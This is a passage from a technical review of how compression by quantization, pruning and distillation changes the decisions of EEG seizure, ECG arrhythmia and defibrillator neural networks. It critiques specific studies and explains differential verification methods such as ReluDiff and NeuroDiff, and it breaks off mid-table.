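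With only two classes, every flip is either harmful or beneficial. With five classes of heartbeat, a decision can also change from one wrong class to another. Some studies count these changes as flips and others don't, so their percentages may not be comparable.

### Which cases flip

A low flip rate is less reassuring if the flips cluster in certain windows, and the best-known evidence of clustering comes from image classifiers. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and compared their most common answer for each image with that of 30 unpruned networks. On a dataset with 1,000 kinds of object, pruning 90% of the weights lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 72.6% and changed the most common answer for 10.3% of test images. These images were already hard for an unpruned network, which classified only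 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all test images. When 85 people inspected a sample, they judged that 44% of the affected images required telling apart closely related classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. They also judged the labels wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images, compared with 9% of the others.

The losses were uneven across classes too. Pruning half of the weights lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, but for 170 of the 1,000 classes the change differed significantly from the average. At 90% pruning, 637 classes differed. Some of these differences are noise, since about 50 of 1,000 classes would pass a test at the 5% level by chance. Storing numbers in 16 bits hardly changes a network, yet 58 classes differed significantly and the most common answer changed on 2,019 images. With one 8-bit method, 119 classes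 differed and the most common answer changed on 2,093 images. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that heavy pruning harms some classes much more than others, but much weaker evidence that 8-bit quantization does.

Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, repeated the analysis on two large collections of chest X-rays, in which some diseases had fewer than 100 training images and others more than 70,000. They trained 30 networks per collection and deleted between 5% and 95% of the weights. Average performance did not fall significantly until 60–65% of the weights were gone, but performance on rare diseases fell earlier and further. They picked out the 5% of images for which disease rankings differed most between the original and heavily pruned networks. The five rarest findings were 3 to 15 times as common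 in these images as in the rest. Six radiologists rated these images as slightly harder to diagnose and lower in quality, but the differences were not statistically significant. The study measured changes in how the networks ranked diseases, so it doesn't show how many diagnoses would flip at a fixed threshold.

These are studies of images, and a seizure detector with two classes and a few thousand weights is a very different network. The closest match is an EEG study of sleep. Batizi and Valavi (2026), in *Is 4 Bits Enough for EEG Sleep Staging?*, trained networks to assign 30-second windows from 78 healthy people to five stages of wakefulness and sleep. They then counted how many of about 195,000 windows changed stage after quantization. For their smaller network, with 55,000 parameters, the results included:

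| Version | Change in average F1 (percentage points) | Windows that changed |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integers | −0.07 | 2.2% |
| 4-bit | −1.98 | 10.0% |
| 4-bit, with 8-bit first and last layers | −0.25 | 3.9% |
| 4-bit, quantization-aware training | −0.31 | 9.4% |
| Original, retrained from a new random start | 0 | 15.2% |

Of the two repaired 4-bit versions, the one that used quantization-aware training, which lets the weights drift from the original's, changed more than twice as many decisions as the one that kept its first and last layers at 8 bits. Their F1 scores are almost the same, so a developer who looked only at F1 would have no reason to prefer either.

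The changes were also uneven across sleep stages and people. With a slightly coarser 4-bit format, the share of deep-sleep windows that the network recognized fell by almost 10 percentage points. This was the largest drop for any stage, and deep sleep was also the rarest stage. The same people tended to lose accuracy in both of the main networks that Batizi and Valavi tested, and the cause is unclear. For a device that one person wears, this may matter more than the average loss, because a small average loss could be a large loss for that patient.

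Comparable counts for seizure or arrhythmia networks are hard to find, because most studies report totals for each network. *Accuracy-Constrained CNN Pruning for Efficient and Reliable EEG-Based Seizure Detection* (2025) compares tables of correct and incorrect decisions before and after pruning. These tables can show a change in sensitivity, but they give only the minimum number of flipped decisions. In *A Case Study of Artificial Neural Network Compression Methods*, Hołda, Wasielewska-Michniewska and colleagues (2026) judge compressed ECG networks by the probability that a positive recording scores higher than a negative one. This measure doesn't depend on a threshold, so if compression lowered all scores equally, the measure would stay the same while the device missed more cases.

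In a seizure monitor, flips are probably most common in windows near the threshold, such as those containing faint seizures or the first seconds of a seizure that builds up gradually. If so, delayed detection may be an early sign of trouble. *ArrythML* (2026) reports a possibly related effect in ECG, where 8-bit quantization impaired a very small network's ability to reproduce subtle variations in the waveform.

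### When a flip is an improvement

Matching the original is not a clinical aim in itself. In *Atrial Fibrillation Detection Using Weight-Pruned, Log-Quantised Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), a network kept its accuracy after losing 90% of its weights, and its sensitivity rose by 0.7%. In the sleep study, the original networks had labelled too many windows as deep sleep. The quantized copies used that label less often, which also removed some errors. The original may also perform poorly. The detector with the best F1 score in the test by Dan and colleagues caught only 37% of seizures, and a perfect copy would miss the same ones.

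If a developer has enough labelled recordings to measure the compressed network's sensitivity, false alarms and delay, those results matter more than its agreement with the original. Agreement is useful when such recordings are scarce, as they often are for rare seizures and rhythms, because it lets the developer rely on evidence already collected for the original. A beneficial flip weakens the case for relying on that evidence as much as a harmful one does, and it may be due to chance. *HiFA4* (2026), which describes a 4-bit method for language models, reports harmful flips separately because beneficial ones often come from noise that happens to correct a borderline error. The two kinds also have different consequences for a patient, so ten fewer false alarms may not make up for one missed seizure.

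Unlike measuring accuracy, counting flips doesn't require labels. A developer can run both networks on months of unlabelled recordings and ask a neurologist or cardiologist to review only the stretches where their alarms differ. Finding rare kinds of flip will still require many recordings.

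## Measured effects on seizure, arrhythmia and defibrillator networks

Most studies of compressed EEG and ECG networks report average scores, which can at best show the minimum number of decisions that changed after compression. Some of these averages are also weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers tested the original and compressed networks on different data or used data from the same patients for training and testing.

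### Two EEG networks at 8 bits

Rounding to 8 bits barely changed one EEG network's AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) but reduced another's to little better than guessing. The AUC is the probability that a random seizure window scores higher than a random window without a seizure. *Efficient EEG Seizure Detection Using INT8 Quantization* (Ahlawat, 2026) describes the first network, a convolutional seizure detector trained on 18 channels of CHB-MIT.

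| Version | Size | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 32-bit | 1.63 MB | 0.9617 |
| 8-bit, post-training (three variants) | 0.44 MB | 0.9609 to 0.9617 |
| 8-bit, quantization-aware training | 0.44 MB | 0.9628 |

The AUC fell by 0.0008 in the worst of these versions. This means that out of 10,000 pairs of one seizure window and one ordinary window, the compressed network ranked a net 8 fewer pairs correctly. Ahlawat takes the gain of 0.0011 from quantization-aware training as confirmation that simulated rounding makes the network more robust to noise, but the gain is too small to support that without repeated training runs for comparison.

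The AUC, like the measure Hołda and colleagues used for ECG, can't show whether a network's outputs have shifted relative to the threshold. Ahlawat doesn't report sensitivity at a fixed threshold for the quantized versions.

The test may also have been easy. Each eight-second window starts four seconds after the previous one, so neighbouring windows share half their signal. The study used 6,241 windows for training, 2,675 for validation and 2,229 for testing, which is a split of 56%, 24% and 20% rather than the 60–20–20 given in the text. It mentions no separation by patient or recording. If the split was random, a test window with neighbours on both sides had about an 81% chance of sharing at least half its signal with the training set.

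Leakage of this kind raises the scores of both networks and could also hide differences between them. A network usually has large margins on signals that closely resemble its training data. On a new patient, more windows would probably lie near the threshold, and the same rounding could change the network's decision on more of them. The study's windows total only about 12 hours of EEG, out of several hundred hours in the collection. The study doesn't give the share that contains seizures, so its results can't be converted into false alarms per day.

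For the pruned version with 8 channels, Ahlawat instead reports an accuracy of 95.15%, compared with 96.17% for the original. The original's AUC is 0.9617, and the matching digits seem more likely to be a mix-up than a coincidence. If so, the reported loss of 1.02 points may compare an accuracy with an AUC.

The network that 8-bit rounding nearly destroyed is FEMBA, the large EEG network of Tegon and colleagues. They tested it on a hospital collection of 2,329 people, using the training and test sets that come with the collection. The test set has 74,010 windows of five seconds. Rounding the activations did most of the damage:

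| Weights | Activations | Accuracy, post-training | Accuracy, quantization-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 32-bit | 81.8% (original) | – |
| 8-bit | 32-bit | 81.6% | – |
| 8-bit | 8-bit | 55.9% | 81.0% |
| 4-bit | 8-bit | 55.8% | 80.9% |
| 2-bit | 8-bit | 54.1% | 80.6% |
| 4-bit | 4-bit | 55.0% | 65.4% |

The two classes are about equally common, so an accuracy of 56% is close to chance. Tegon and colleagues attribute the collapse to outliers, activations far larger than the rest. FEMBA belongs to a family of networks called Mamba, which read a signal step by step and update an internal state h:

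h_t = A·h_{t−1} + B·x_t.

Here x_t is the input at step t, and A and B set how much of the old state and the new input to keep. If A is close to 1, a large value fades slowly and affects many later steps. Later parts of the network multiply the result by other numbers that also depend on the signal, so two fairly large values can produce a very large one.

FEMBA's activation steps had to be powers of two, which reduces computation. If most activations lie between −1 and 1 but a few reach 100, the smallest such step that covers 100 with signed 8-bit integers is 1, so every ordinary activation rounds to −1, 0 or 1. A smaller step would clip the outliers. Calibrating with between 5% and 20% of the training windows, balancing the classes and correcting for systematic rounding errors didn't help. If the outliers come from the network's design, a better calibration sample can't remove them, but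 quantization-aware training can because it changes the weights that produce the activations.

Part of the collapse may be due to a misplaced threshold. The fully 8-bit version had an accuracy of 56% but an AUC of 0.77, which means it ranked a normal and an abnormal window correctly relative to each other about 77% of the time. If the scores of normal and abnormal windows followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would classify about 70% of windows correctly. On that assumption, 12 of the 26 percentage points of lost accuracy came from poorer separation between the classes, and the other 14 from a shift in the scores relative to the threshold. The study doesn't report results with a refitted threshold, so this explanation is a guess.

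Quantization-aware training left accuracy 0.8 points below the original, which implies that at least 600 windows changed classification. The sleep study suggests that the true number is much higher. The team then ran a quantized FEMBA on a microcontroller, using a toolchain designed to match the computer version bit for bit.

FEMBA's result is also weak evidence about seizures. Its labels only separate normal from abnormal EEG, and an EEG can be abnormal for many reasons other than epilepsy, although the paper calls the task "epilepsy detection" at one point. Together, the two studies suggest that a network's architecture can matter more than the number of bits. A developer who moves from a convolutional detector to a newer design can't assume that 8 bits will be as harmless as before.

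### Small losses of accuracy in ECG networks

*Compressed Deep Learning to Classify Arrhythmia in an Embedded Wearable Device* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) is an early example of compression for a wearable heart monitor. It used ten-second ECGs from 28,308 patients of a hospital in Seoul and kept a tenth of the patients for testing. The original network was a ResNet, a deep convolutional network in which groups of layers add their input to their output. Compression reduced its weights from 743 MB to 76 KB and its accuracy from 98.4% to 97.2%.

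Lee and colleagues' compressed network had an error rate of 2.8%, three-quarters higher than the original's 1.6%. That is about 34 more wrong results in a test set of about 2,800 patients, though they call the performance almost the same. They don't give the original's sensitivity, so the extra errors could be missed arrhythmias, false alarms or both.

Compression may not even be the main cause. Rounding 32-bit weights to 8 bits makes a network four times smaller, not ten thousand times, so most of the reduction must have come from somewhere else, such as a smaller design. The embedded networks also received a coarser signal. The hospital recorded 200 samples per second, and the researchers reduced this to 100 or 50:

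| Embedded network | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 100 samples per second | 99.1% | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| ResNet, 50 samples per second | 98.7% | 96.1% | 97.3% |
| MobileNet, 100 samples per second | 98.3% | 97.6% | 97.9% |
| MobileNet, 50 samples per second | 98.2% | 96.3% | 97.2% |

At 100 samples per second, the embedded ResNet was 0.2 points less accurate than the original. Halving the sampling rate lowered its accuracy by another 0.9 points, mostly through more false alarms. When a study changes the input and the network together, it is easy to attribute a loss of accuracy to the wrong change. MobileNet, which was designed for small devices, was nearly as accurate and ran in half the time. Six of the eleven authors worked for HUINNO, a company in Seoul.

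In *Real-Time Cardiac Arrhythmia Classification Using TinyML on Ultra-Low-Cost Microcontrollers*, Zambrano-de la Torre, Guzman-Alfaro and colleagues (2026) put a heartbeat classifier on a much smaller device, the Arduino UNO, a cheap hobby board with 32 KB of storage and 2 KB of working memory. The classifier sorts MIT-BIH beats into normal, ventricular and supraventricular. Post-training quantization to 8 bits reduced the network from 85.2 to 21.9 KB and its accuracy from 98.3% to 97.6%.

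Unlike most such studies, this one also compared the two networks' outputs case by case. The researchers plotted the 8-bit network's probabilities against the original's and found R² = 0.992. R² is the share of the variation in one set that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for, so 1 means a perfect fit. They conclude that quantization preserved the decision boundaries.

A high R² between the two networks' probabilities doesn't show that their decisions match. Most heartbeats are easy to classify, and a network gives them probabilities near 0 or 1. These beats account for nearly all the variation, so they largely determine R², while the decisions at risk are the few near the boundary. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 beats, both networks give 475 beats a probability of abnormality of 1 and another 475 a probability of 0. The last 50 are borderline, and quantization lowers the probability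 from 0.55 to 0.45 for 25 of them and raises it from 0.45 to 0.55 for the other 25. R² is then about 0.998, which is higher than in the Arduino study, even though all 50 borderline decisions, 5% of the total, have flipped.

The study's own accuracy figures also count against the conclusion. A loss of 0.7 points means that at least 0.7% of beats changed from right to wrong. That is about 140 beats if the test set was a fifth of the three classes, or roughly 20,000 beats. The size of the loss is somewhat uncertain, because the 8-bit network's accuracy (97.6%) is also given as the original's average sensitivity.

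It is also unclear which network the researchers tested. Zambrano-de la Torre and colleagues report a total of about 18,500 parameters, but the layers they list would have about 250,000, nearly all of them in the first dense layer. At one byte each, these would need about 250 KB, far more than the board can store.

The researchers acknowledge that beats from the same person could appear in both the training and test sets, which probably inflated both accuracies. They also recorded 35 healthy volunteers to check that the device worked, but had no expert labels for those recordings and computed no scores. They could still have run both versions of the network on the recordings and counted how many decisions differed.

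### What happened to sensitivity

Two other ECG studies report sensitivity before and after compression, with very different results. *ArrythML* uses autoencoders, networks that learn to compress a signal and then reconstruct it. The researchers trained them only on normal heartbeats, so they should reconstruct abnormal beats poorly. The device reports an abnormality when the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold of the mean error on normal training beats plus one standard deviation.

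The sensitivity of the dense version fell from 94.2% to 85.2% after quantization-aware training with 8 bits, and that of the convolutional version from 87.8% to 83.5%. Nine points would be a serious loss for a heart monitor, but more than the number of bits had changed. For the dense version, the comparison looks like this:

| | Original | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal segments used for training | 6,075 | 5,188, without atypical ones |
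| Error threshold | 0.082 | 0.052 |
| Segments used for testing | 1,911 | over 95,000 |
| Sensitivity | 94.2% | 85.2% |

The 1,911 segments came from the same pool as the original network's training data, and that pool left out premature ventricular beats. The larger set, which covered nearly all the beats in 44 recordings, was probably much harder, and the original might have done just as badly on it. The researchers also retrained the 8-bit networks on cleaner data because the first attempt performed poorly, so the final results may understate how much quantization alone would reduce performance.

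*ArrythML* also reports a refined evaluation, in which the accuracy of the dense 8-bit version rose from 70% to 82% after the researchers removed recordings that had produced many of the false positives, along with some noisy or ambiguous segments. This helps to explain the errors, but a monitor in clinical use would still have to work for patients whose heartbeats have an unusual shape.

The researchers ran the same 8-bit networks in a simulator and on the microcontroller. The dense version was 69.79% accurate in the simulator and 69.68% accurate on the microcontroller. Over 95,000 segments, this difference means that at least 100 decisions changed.

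In *From Foundation ECG Models to NISQ Learners*, the original is ECGFounder, a network with 76.3 million parameters that its developers had pretrained on more than ten million ECGs. The researchers adapted it to a two-class task and distilled it into a ResNet with 3.8 million parameters and a small convolutional network with 33,000. They used one ECG lead and averaged the results over five divisions of the data. The second dataset, PTB-XL, is a large public ECG collection. With a distillation temperature of 2, the results were:

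| Dataset and network | Sensitivity | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH, teacher | 99.0% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| MIT-BIH, ResNet student | 97.6% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| MIT-BIH, small student | 95.0% | 67.6% | 66.9% |
| PTB-XL, teacher | 95.1% | 86.3% | 80.6% |
| PTB-XL, ResNet student | 82.2% | 76.1% | 74.8% |
| PTB-XL, small student | 80.3% | 73.7% | 72.1% |

The researchers conclude that student networks keep sensitivity more readily than precision, so compression mainly adds false positives. For a device meant to catch dangerous rhythms, false positives would be better than missed events. The MIT-BIH results fit this conclusion but support it less strongly than they appear to. They imply that about two-thirds of the windows were positive, so a program that called every window positive would have a sensitivity of 100% and an accuracy and precision of about 66%. The ResNet student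 was hardly better. Its averages imply that it correctly cleared only about 8% of the negative windows, so its high sensitivity mostly reflects calling almost every window positive.

On PTB-XL, the ResNet student missed 17.8% of positive windows, more than three times the teacher's 4.9%. This comparison is uncertain because the teacher's reported figures are inconsistent. A precision of 86.3% and a sensitivity of 95.1% give an F1 score of about 90%, but the paper reports 82%.

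The researchers didn't train any students on labels alone, so the study can't show how much of the students' behaviour came from the teacher. They also didn't report how often the students agreed with the teacher, although they had stored the teacher's logits for every window and could have counted the disagreements.

### A defibrillator network on new patients

Of these studies, the defibrillator research best separates training patients from test patients. An automated external defibrillator analyses the heart rhythm and tells bystanders whether to give a shock. Bystanders usually have to stop chest compressions during the analysis because compressions distort the ECG. *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* describes three small convolutional networks that classify eight seconds of ECG while compressions continue.

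The first network estimates the probability that the rhythm needs a shock. If this is at least 0.70, a second network, trained mostly on shockable rhythms, checks the decision. Otherwise a third network, trained mostly on non-shockable rhythms, checks it. If the first network and the one checking it disagree, the result is indeterminate, and the researchers scored it as "no shock".

The researchers trained the networks on six public ECG databases and tested them on recordings from 464 other people, supplied by the manufacturer Defibtech. They repeated the experiment with 15 different splits of the training data. The test signals were artificial mixtures of clean ECGs and chest-compression artifacts recorded from other patients. The artifact had the same power as the heart signal in half of the twelve test conditions and twice the power in the other half.

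Post-training quantization to 8 bits reduced the three networks from 5.15 to 1.45 MiB. With the threshold still at 0.70, the average results hardly moved:

| Rhythm | People | American Heart Association target | Largest change after quantization (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (sinus) rhythm | 169 | specificity above 99% | 0.07 |
| Other non-shockable rhythms | 214 | specificity above 95% | 0.08 |
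| Ventricular fibrillation | 41 | sensitivity above 90% | 0.16 |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 31 | sensitivity above 75% | 0.33 |
| Asystole | 9 | specificity above 95% | 1.48 |

The researchers stress that quantization changed none of the twelve verdicts on whether the networks met the association's targets. Six were failures both before and after, all in tests where the artifact was stronger than the heart signal. Quantization moved the averages behind these verdicts by at most 0.08 points, too little to change any of them, because the narrowest pass was by 0.20 points and the narrowest miss by 0.33.

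The verdicts also leave out the most dangerous error, failing to shock a patient who needs it. The association requires at least 200 cases of ventricular fibrillation and 50 of rapid ventricular tachycardia to judge sensitivity, and the test had too few of both. The researchers therefore based their verdicts only on normal rhythm and the other non-shockable rhythms. The small changes in sensitivity are encouraging, but 41 people can't represent every form of ventricular fibrillation.

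For asystole, each condition has 540 decisions, one for each combination of nine people, four artifact recordings and 15 divisions of the training data. If the researchers quantized the networks from all 15 divisions, a change of 1.48 percentage points is a net change of eight decisions.

Two quantization choices had much larger effects than these averages suggest. One was to keep the last few layers of each network, the classifier head, in 32-bit numbers. The head receives features from earlier layers and the logarithm of the signal's amplitude before rescaling. The features are never negative and the logarithm always is, so an 8-bit range wide enough for both wastes many of its levels. Quantizing the head too would have saved another 4.3% of storage, but it raised the largest change in predicted probability more than a hundredfold.

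The head has only 8,385 of the 441,921 parameters in each network, so this keeps the compressed network close to the original while adding little to its size. Similarly, keeping the outer layers at higher precision prevented many flips in the sleep study. The result also shows why it is useful to check the largest change as well as the average. The researchers report the ratio but not the two probabilities, so readers can't tell how close the final version came to changing a shock decision.

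The other choice was how to draw the calibration sample. When the researchers drew 4,396 samples in proportion to the training data, only four were asystole, and the quantized networks lost 6.5 points of specificity on that rhythm while the other results barely changed. The device would more often have advised a shock for a flat line, which a shock does not help. Drawing equally from every rhythm and adding artificial examples of asystole removed the loss. The size of the effect is very uncertain with nine test patients, but the cause is plausible because the signal in asystole is so weak.

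Two of the paper's four authors work for Defibtech, which makes defibrillators. Even so, the test is more demanding than the others described here because none of its patients came from the training databases. However, the researchers ran the networks on a server processor, not a defibrillator.

### Refitting the threshold

To see whether quantization had shifted the best threshold, the defibrillator researchers repeated their original threshold selection with the quantized networks. They tried thresholds in steps of 0.04 on validation recordings, kept those that met the sensitivity targets under strong artifact, and chose the one with the highest specificity. This gave a threshold of 0.66 instead of 0.70, which corresponds to a drop from 0.85 to 0.66 in the margin.

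The change in threshold from 0.70 to 0.66 is a single step on the search grid. A very small change in the scores can be enough to make a neighbouring step the best choice, so this isn't evidence of a large shift. But the smallest margin by which the networks met the requirements on the validation recordings also shrank. For the original networks it was 0.21 points, on sensitivity to ventricular fibrillation. For the quantized networks it was 0.15 points, on specificity for normal rhythm. The paper's advice to refit the threshold seems sensible, since refitting takes little effort. However, its test results for the quantized networks use the old threshold of 0.70, and it doesn't report how they perform on the 464 test patients at 0.66.

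How much refitting the threshold can repair depends on the kind of error. If compression lowers every margin by 0.3, lowering the threshold by 0.3 restores every original decision. If it lowers half of the margins by 0.3 and raises the other half by 0.3, no threshold can restore every decision, because windows that had the same score in the original now have different ones. A new threshold might recover much of FEMBA's lost accuracy if its scores shifted by similar amounts, but it can't improve how the model ranks windows.

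Refitting the threshold can also cause flips. Suppose both versions of the first defibrillator network give a patient's rhythm a probability of 0.68. The original, with a threshold of 0.70, proposes no shock, while the quantized version, with a refitted threshold of 0.66, proposes one. The final decision still depends on the second check. Refitting may still be worthwhile if it improves sensitivity on the validation recordings. A developer who wants to rely on evidence collected for the original should therefore compare the two versions at the thresholds each will use on the device.

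*ArrythML* also set new thresholds, and its change was much larger, from 0.082 for the original dense network to 0.052 for the 8-bit version. A beat with a reconstruction error of 0.06 is therefore normal by the original threshold but abnormal by the new one. Keeping the old threshold would probably have made the 8-bit version much less sensitive, because its errors on normal beats were smaller as well.

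### What the studies did not measure

None of these seven studies reports how many decisions changed between the original and the compressed network. Several also lack a simpler measurement that would make their averages more useful:

| Study | Test data | Compression | Reported effect | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahlawat | CHB-MIT, overlapping windows, no stated split by patient | 8-bit | AUC from 0.962 to between 0.961 and 0.963 | Sensitivity at a fixed threshold, false alarms per day |
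| Tegon and colleagues | Normal and abnormal EEG, standard test set | 8-bit | Accuracy from 81.8% to 55.9%, or 81.0% with quantization-aware training | Seizure detection, accuracy with a refitted threshold |
| Lee and colleagues | About 2,800 new patients | Much smaller embedded network | Accuracy from 98.4% to 97.2% | Sensitivity of the original, separate effect of the sampling rate |
| Zambrano-de la Torre and colleagues | MIT-BIH, patients shared with training | 8-bit | Accuracy from 98.3% to 97.6% | Performance on new patients, changes near the decision boundary |
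| *ArrythML* | MIT-BIH, different test sets for the two versions | 8-bit, quantization-aware training | Sensitivity from 94.2% to 85.2% (dense version) | Both versions on the same segments |
| *From Foundation ECG Models to NISQ Learners* | MIT-BIH and PTB-XL, five-fold | Distillation | Sensitivity from 99.0% to 97.6% on MIT-BIH and from 95.1% to 82.2% on PTB-XL (ResNet student) | Agreement with the teacher, students trained without it |
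| *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* | 464 new patients, artificial mixtures | 8-bit, except the classifier head | Changes of at most 0.33 points, or 1.48 for asystole | Test results at the refitted threshold, enough shockable rhythms for a verdict |

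## What it means to prove two networks similar, and how the bounds are computed

Running both networks on months of recordings shows how often they disagree on those recordings. A proof covers every signal in an input region, usually all signals that differ from one recorded window by at most δ at every sample. The region contains too many signals to test one by one. The Swedish ECG network takes 320 samples, so even if each sample could only stay the same or move one step up or down, the region would contain more than 10^152 signals.

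A proof holds only inside its region, though. With a δ of a few microvolts, the region around a recorded seizure covers that seizure with slightly different noise, but not a later seizure. It may not even cover the same waveform shifted by a few samples, because a steep signal changes by more than δ from one sample to the next. Developers therefore have to repeat the proof for many recorded windows, or look for a kind of similarity that they can prove on much larger regions.

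### Definitions of similarity

Let f be the original network and f′ the compressed one. The two are ε-similar on a region if

|f′ᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ ε for every signal x in the region and every class i,

where fᵢ is the logit of class i. Same-class equivalence requires only that the same class has the largest logit in both networks, again for every signal in the region.

Neither property implies the other. If the original's logits are 0.55 and 0.45 and the copy's are 0.45 and 0.55, each has moved by only 0.1, but the class has changed. Doubling every logit keeps the class but can change the logits by a large amount. Doubling can also change an alarm, because a margin of 1 gives a seizure probability of 0.73 and a margin of 2 gives 0.88. A device with a threshold of 0.8 would therefore treat the window as positive only after the doubling. For such a device, the developer can subtract 1.39 from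 the seizure logit of both networks before comparing them, so that they give the same class exactly when their seizure probabilities are on the same side of the threshold.

A small enough ε does guarantee the same class when the margin is large. If no logit moves by more than ε, the logit of the original's chosen class falls by at most ε and a rival's rises by at most ε. Therefore

compressed margin ≥ original margin − 2ε,

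and the class stays the same wherever the original margin exceeds 2ε. The seizure with a margin of 1.7 remains a seizure if ε is below 0.85. At a probability threshold of 0.8, ε must be no larger than about 0.155.

This rule assumes the worst case, in which the two logits move in opposite directions. If both fall by 0.3, the margin doesn't change. With two classes, bounding the change in the margin directly is therefore better. Applying the rule also requires the original's smallest margin over the whole region, not just its margin on the recorded window. A developer can check the recorded window alone by running both networks on it.

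Same-class equivalence is usually false on a large region, because pruning almost always moves the decision boundary a little. *Revisiting Differential Verification* therefore proposes to require the same class only where the original is confident, for instance where it gives its chosen class a probability of at least 0.9. With two classes, this is the same as a margin of at least

ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2.

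With five classes of heartbeat, a margin of 2.2 over every rival is necessary for a probability of 0.9 but not sufficient. If all four margins are exactly 2.2, the probability is 0.69. The method checks every signal that meets the margin condition, so its proofs remain sound but cover more signals than required.

The confidence level should depend on how the device makes decisions. A guarantee at 0.9 does not cover a seizure that the original detects with a probability of 0.85, even though a device with a threshold of 0.8 would flag that window. If a network rarely reaches 0.9 during seizures, the guarantee covers few of them. All these properties also use the original as the reference whether or not it is right, unlike local implication, which requires one network to be right wherever the other is.

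### Why separate robustness proofs are not enough

A network is robust on a region if it gives every signal there the same class. Many tools can prove this for a single network, and two such proofs are sometimes enough to compare two networks. If both are robust on a region and agree on the recorded window, they agree on the whole region.

If only one of the two networks is robust on a region, they must disagree somewhere in it, but the robustness results don't show how much of the region they disagree on. If neither is robust, they may or may not disagree. For example, two identical networks agree on every signal, but neither is robust on a region that their decision boundary crosses.

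Suppose the original reports a seizure when some measure of activity exceeds 1.00, and the region runs from 0.90 to 1.10. A copy with its boundary at 1.01 disagrees with the original on 5% of the region, and a copy with its boundary at 1.08 disagrees on 40%. All three networks fail a robustness check, so near the threshold a developer has to compare each copy directly with the original.

### Following both networks together

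Suppose quantization rounds a weight of 1.9 to 2, and the input x ranges from 0 to 10. The original neuron computes ReLU(1.9x), which lies between 0 and 19, and the compressed neuron computes ReLU(2x), which lies between 0 and 20. A tool that keeps only these two ranges must allow for either output being 0 while the other is at its maximum, so its bounds on the difference (compressed minus original) are −19 and 20.

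Neither extreme can happen, because both neurons receive the same x. Their difference is 2x − 1.9x = 0.1x, which lies between 0 and 1. Differential verification preserves this relationship by bounding the difference itself at every layer.

*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) showed that bounding two networks separately can fail even when they are identical. Paulsen, Wang and Wang joined two identical networks into one that outputs the difference between them, which is always zero, and gave it to two leading verifiers. One ran out of time after several hours, and the other could not have found a proof however long it ran. Their own tool, ReluDiff, took less than a second.

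ReluDiff adds up the new and inherited error at each layer, as in the earlier identity, but uses ranges instead of single numbers. In an example from Paulsen and colleagues, input x₁ lies between 4 and 6, and input x₂ lies between 1 and 5. Rounding the weights to whole numbers changes the first neuron from ReLU(1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂) to ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂). Before the ReLU, the difference is 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂, which lies between 0.5 and 1.1.

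The ReLU is the difficult step. The original neuron's input can be anything from −2.9 to 9.3 and the compressed neuron's anything from −2 to 10, so each ReLU is off for some signals in the region and on for others. A ReLU never enlarges or reverses a difference, so the difference between the two outputs lies between 0 and 1.1. Bounding each output separately would give a much wider range for the difference, from −9.3 to 10.

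Each of the two neurons can be always off, always on or undecided, which makes nine combinations. The bounds become loose when at least one neuron is undecided, and each later layer can make them looser. At the output of the example network, ReluDiff's bounds are −0.53 and 6.81, while analyzing the two networks separately gives −25.76 and 22.93.

If the final bounds are wider than ε, ReluDiff tests specific inputs. If one violates ε-similarity, the tool returns it as a counterexample, which a neurologist or cardiologist could inspect if the networks came from a monitor. Otherwise it splits the region in two along one input dimension and analyses each half. Smaller regions leave fewer ReLUs undecided. ReLU(2x) is undecided when x ranges from −1 to 1, but it is always off from −1 to 0 and always on from 0 to 1.

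Splitting the range of the wrong input doubles the work without improving the bounds. Earlier tools split the input that most affected a network's output. ReluDiff instead estimates how much each input affects the difference between the networks, using the difference in their slopes and the width of the input's range. For one property of some aircraft networks, it needed about 66,000 pieces, while an earlier tool needed more than 66 million.

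Paulsen and colleagues tested 49 networks. Forty-five advise pilots on avoiding collisions and have 5 inputs and 300 hidden neurons each. Three recognize handwritten digits from 784 pixels and have 300, 1,024 and 4,096 hidden neurons. The remaining network, which is the closest to a wearable monitor, has 500 hidden neurons and uses 561 statistics from a phone's motion sensors to recognize activities such as walking and sitting. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, and no other tool proved more than 413. For the activity network, it proved all 100 in 29 seconds, while the other two tools proved none within half an hour each.

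However, the compression in these tests was very mild. The compressed networks had 16-bit instead of 32-bit floating-point weights, and the image study described earlier suggests that 16-bit storage hardly changes a network. Even so, ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100 properties for the largest digit network when every pixel could change by 3 of 255 grey levels.

### Tighter bounds on undecided neurons

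When both ReLUs are undecided, ReluDiff replaces the difference by two fixed numbers and forgets how it depended on the input. Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NEURODIFF*, keep part of that dependence. Let d be the difference before the ReLUs, with a lowest value l below zero and a highest value u above zero. Their tool, NeuroDiff, bounds the difference after the ReLUs by two linear formulas:

upper bound = (d − l) · u / (u − l),

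lower bound = (d − u) · (−l) / (u − l).

If d runs from −0.4 to 0.4, these bounds become 0.5d + 0.2 and 0.5d − 0.2. For any d, they are 0.4 apart, half the gap between ReluDiff's fixed bounds of −0.4 and 0.4. Because d is a formula in the inputs, terms that would otherwise add up can also cancel in later layers.

NeuroDiff represents some uncertain differences with their own variables so that more terms can cancel. Suppose a difference s, between −0.2 and 0.2, reaches the output along two paths, with weights of 1 and −0.9. Treating the two contributions as unrelated gives a possible output change of up to 0.38. Keeping both as multiples of the same s gives a change of 0.1·s, or at most 0.02. Each new variable adds computation, so NeuroDiff uses them mostly in early layers, where errors can grow the most.

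Paulsen and Wang show the effect of each step on a small network whose weights they round to whole numbers:

| Method | Bounds on the output difference |
|---|---|
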